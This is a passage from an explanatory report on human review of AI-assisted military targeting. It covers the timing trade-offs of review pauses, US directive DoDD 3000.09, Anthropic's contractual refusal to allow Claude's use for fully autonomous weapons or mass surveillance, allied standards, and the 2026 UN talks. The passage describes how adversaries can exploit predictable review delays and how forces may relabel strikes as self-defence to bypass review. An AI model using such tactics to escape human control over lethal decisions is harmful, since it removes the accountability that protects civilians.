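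The disadvantage depends on how long the target stays. A force that pauses for three minutes loses 78% of targets that stay for two minutes on average, 14% of those that stay for 20 minutes and about 0.25% of those that stay for 20 hours. The objection is therefore decisive for a gun that is a ship's last line of defence and trivial for a strike on a bridge. A law or treaty should not impose the same pause on both.

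Reviewers can also work while other steps are under way. If aircraft need 18 minutes to reach the target, a three-minute review during the flight adds no delay, as long as the crew can still turn back. Officers may be reluctant to cancel a strike once the aircraft are on their way, which is a reason to require a second message before the pilots release the weapon.

An enemy can exploit a pause that it knows about. Launcher crews who learn that American reviewers always take five minutes will try to fire and leave within four. Commanders can respond by keeping review times secret, varying them and allowing exceptions for self-defence. However, a force under pressure may come to describe most of its strikes as self-defence.

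The side without a pause has a disadvantage too, because in the example it would strike all 20 mistaken targets each hour instead of 11. Even leaders who care nothing for civilians would be wasting missiles, and some of the mistaken targets might be their own troops. As in the delegation race, whether this outweighs the time saved differs between a cyberattack and an air strike.

### American rules and the dispute with Anthropic

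The US rule in force is still the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, dated 25 January 2023. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating it passed in September 2026, but no new version was public by early December. The 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, realistic trials, and training and procedures suited to each system.

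Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the phrase was unchanged from the 2012 directive and that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify it. The vagueness is somewhat useful because a ship's gun and a planned air strike need different kinds of control, but it does not help the ten reviewers decide whether three minutes is enough.

The directive does not cover the software that proposed the 200 targets, because that software is not a weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense also exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, although the argument from speed is strongest in that field. The directive would cover a swarm of drones that hunted for launchers in the marked area of desert. Just Security favours updating the directive's definitions over replacing them.

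The new targeting doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that the armed forces need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but supplies none. The Pentagon told Bloomberg News that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

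Anthropic tried to set a firmer limit by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a person. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on access to the model for any lawful purpose. Officials denied planning either use, but said a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Neither side conceded, and the Pentagon moved to replace Claude.

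The disagreement was substantive, because the directive permits fully autonomous weapons if they pass the required reviews, and "any lawful purpose" could include them. Anthropic's condition would not have affected the ten reviewers, because a person approves each of their targets, however briefly.

### Allied policies

Allied governments use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares several of their standards. Britain's November 2024 rule requires "appropriate human oversight", while its wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

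A British, American or NATO headquarters could run the hypothetical hour in the same way and claim to comply. The phrases give some guidance, and a lawyer could use any of them to object to a ten-second approval, but none states how much time and information a reviewer must have, or how much power to refuse.

### The UN talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days of formal meetings on a shared draft. *Rolling text* (2025), one version of that draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".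 Nothing in the draft was final until the group had agreed on all of it.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) welcomed the draft as a fair reflection of where governments agreed. Others feared that the draft would lose its substance as governments sought agreement. At the March session, Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

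The group adopted its report on 4 September, and its chair presented it a week later at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of war, and it includes measures on risk and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take, and saw no case for new restrictions. According to the United Nations, Turkey stated that the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control.

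There is therefore less agreement than the shared wording suggests, since an autonomous drone with a four-hour limit could satisfy Turkey's reading and fail a stricter one. The text also covers only weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so it would not apply to a headquarters where software proposes targets and people approve them three minutes later.

Supporters of a treaty wanted negotiations in 2027, with 25 days of meetings. On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Fakti's *UN begins debate on "killer robots"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. But the decision to open negotiations was up to the convention's conference in Geneva, where a single country can block agreement.

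That conference ended on 21 November without a mandate for a treaty, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Countries that wanted such rules, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, softened their positions in the last hours because they feared getting nothing.

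The 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument without saying whether it would be binding, and the experts will report back in 2028. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.
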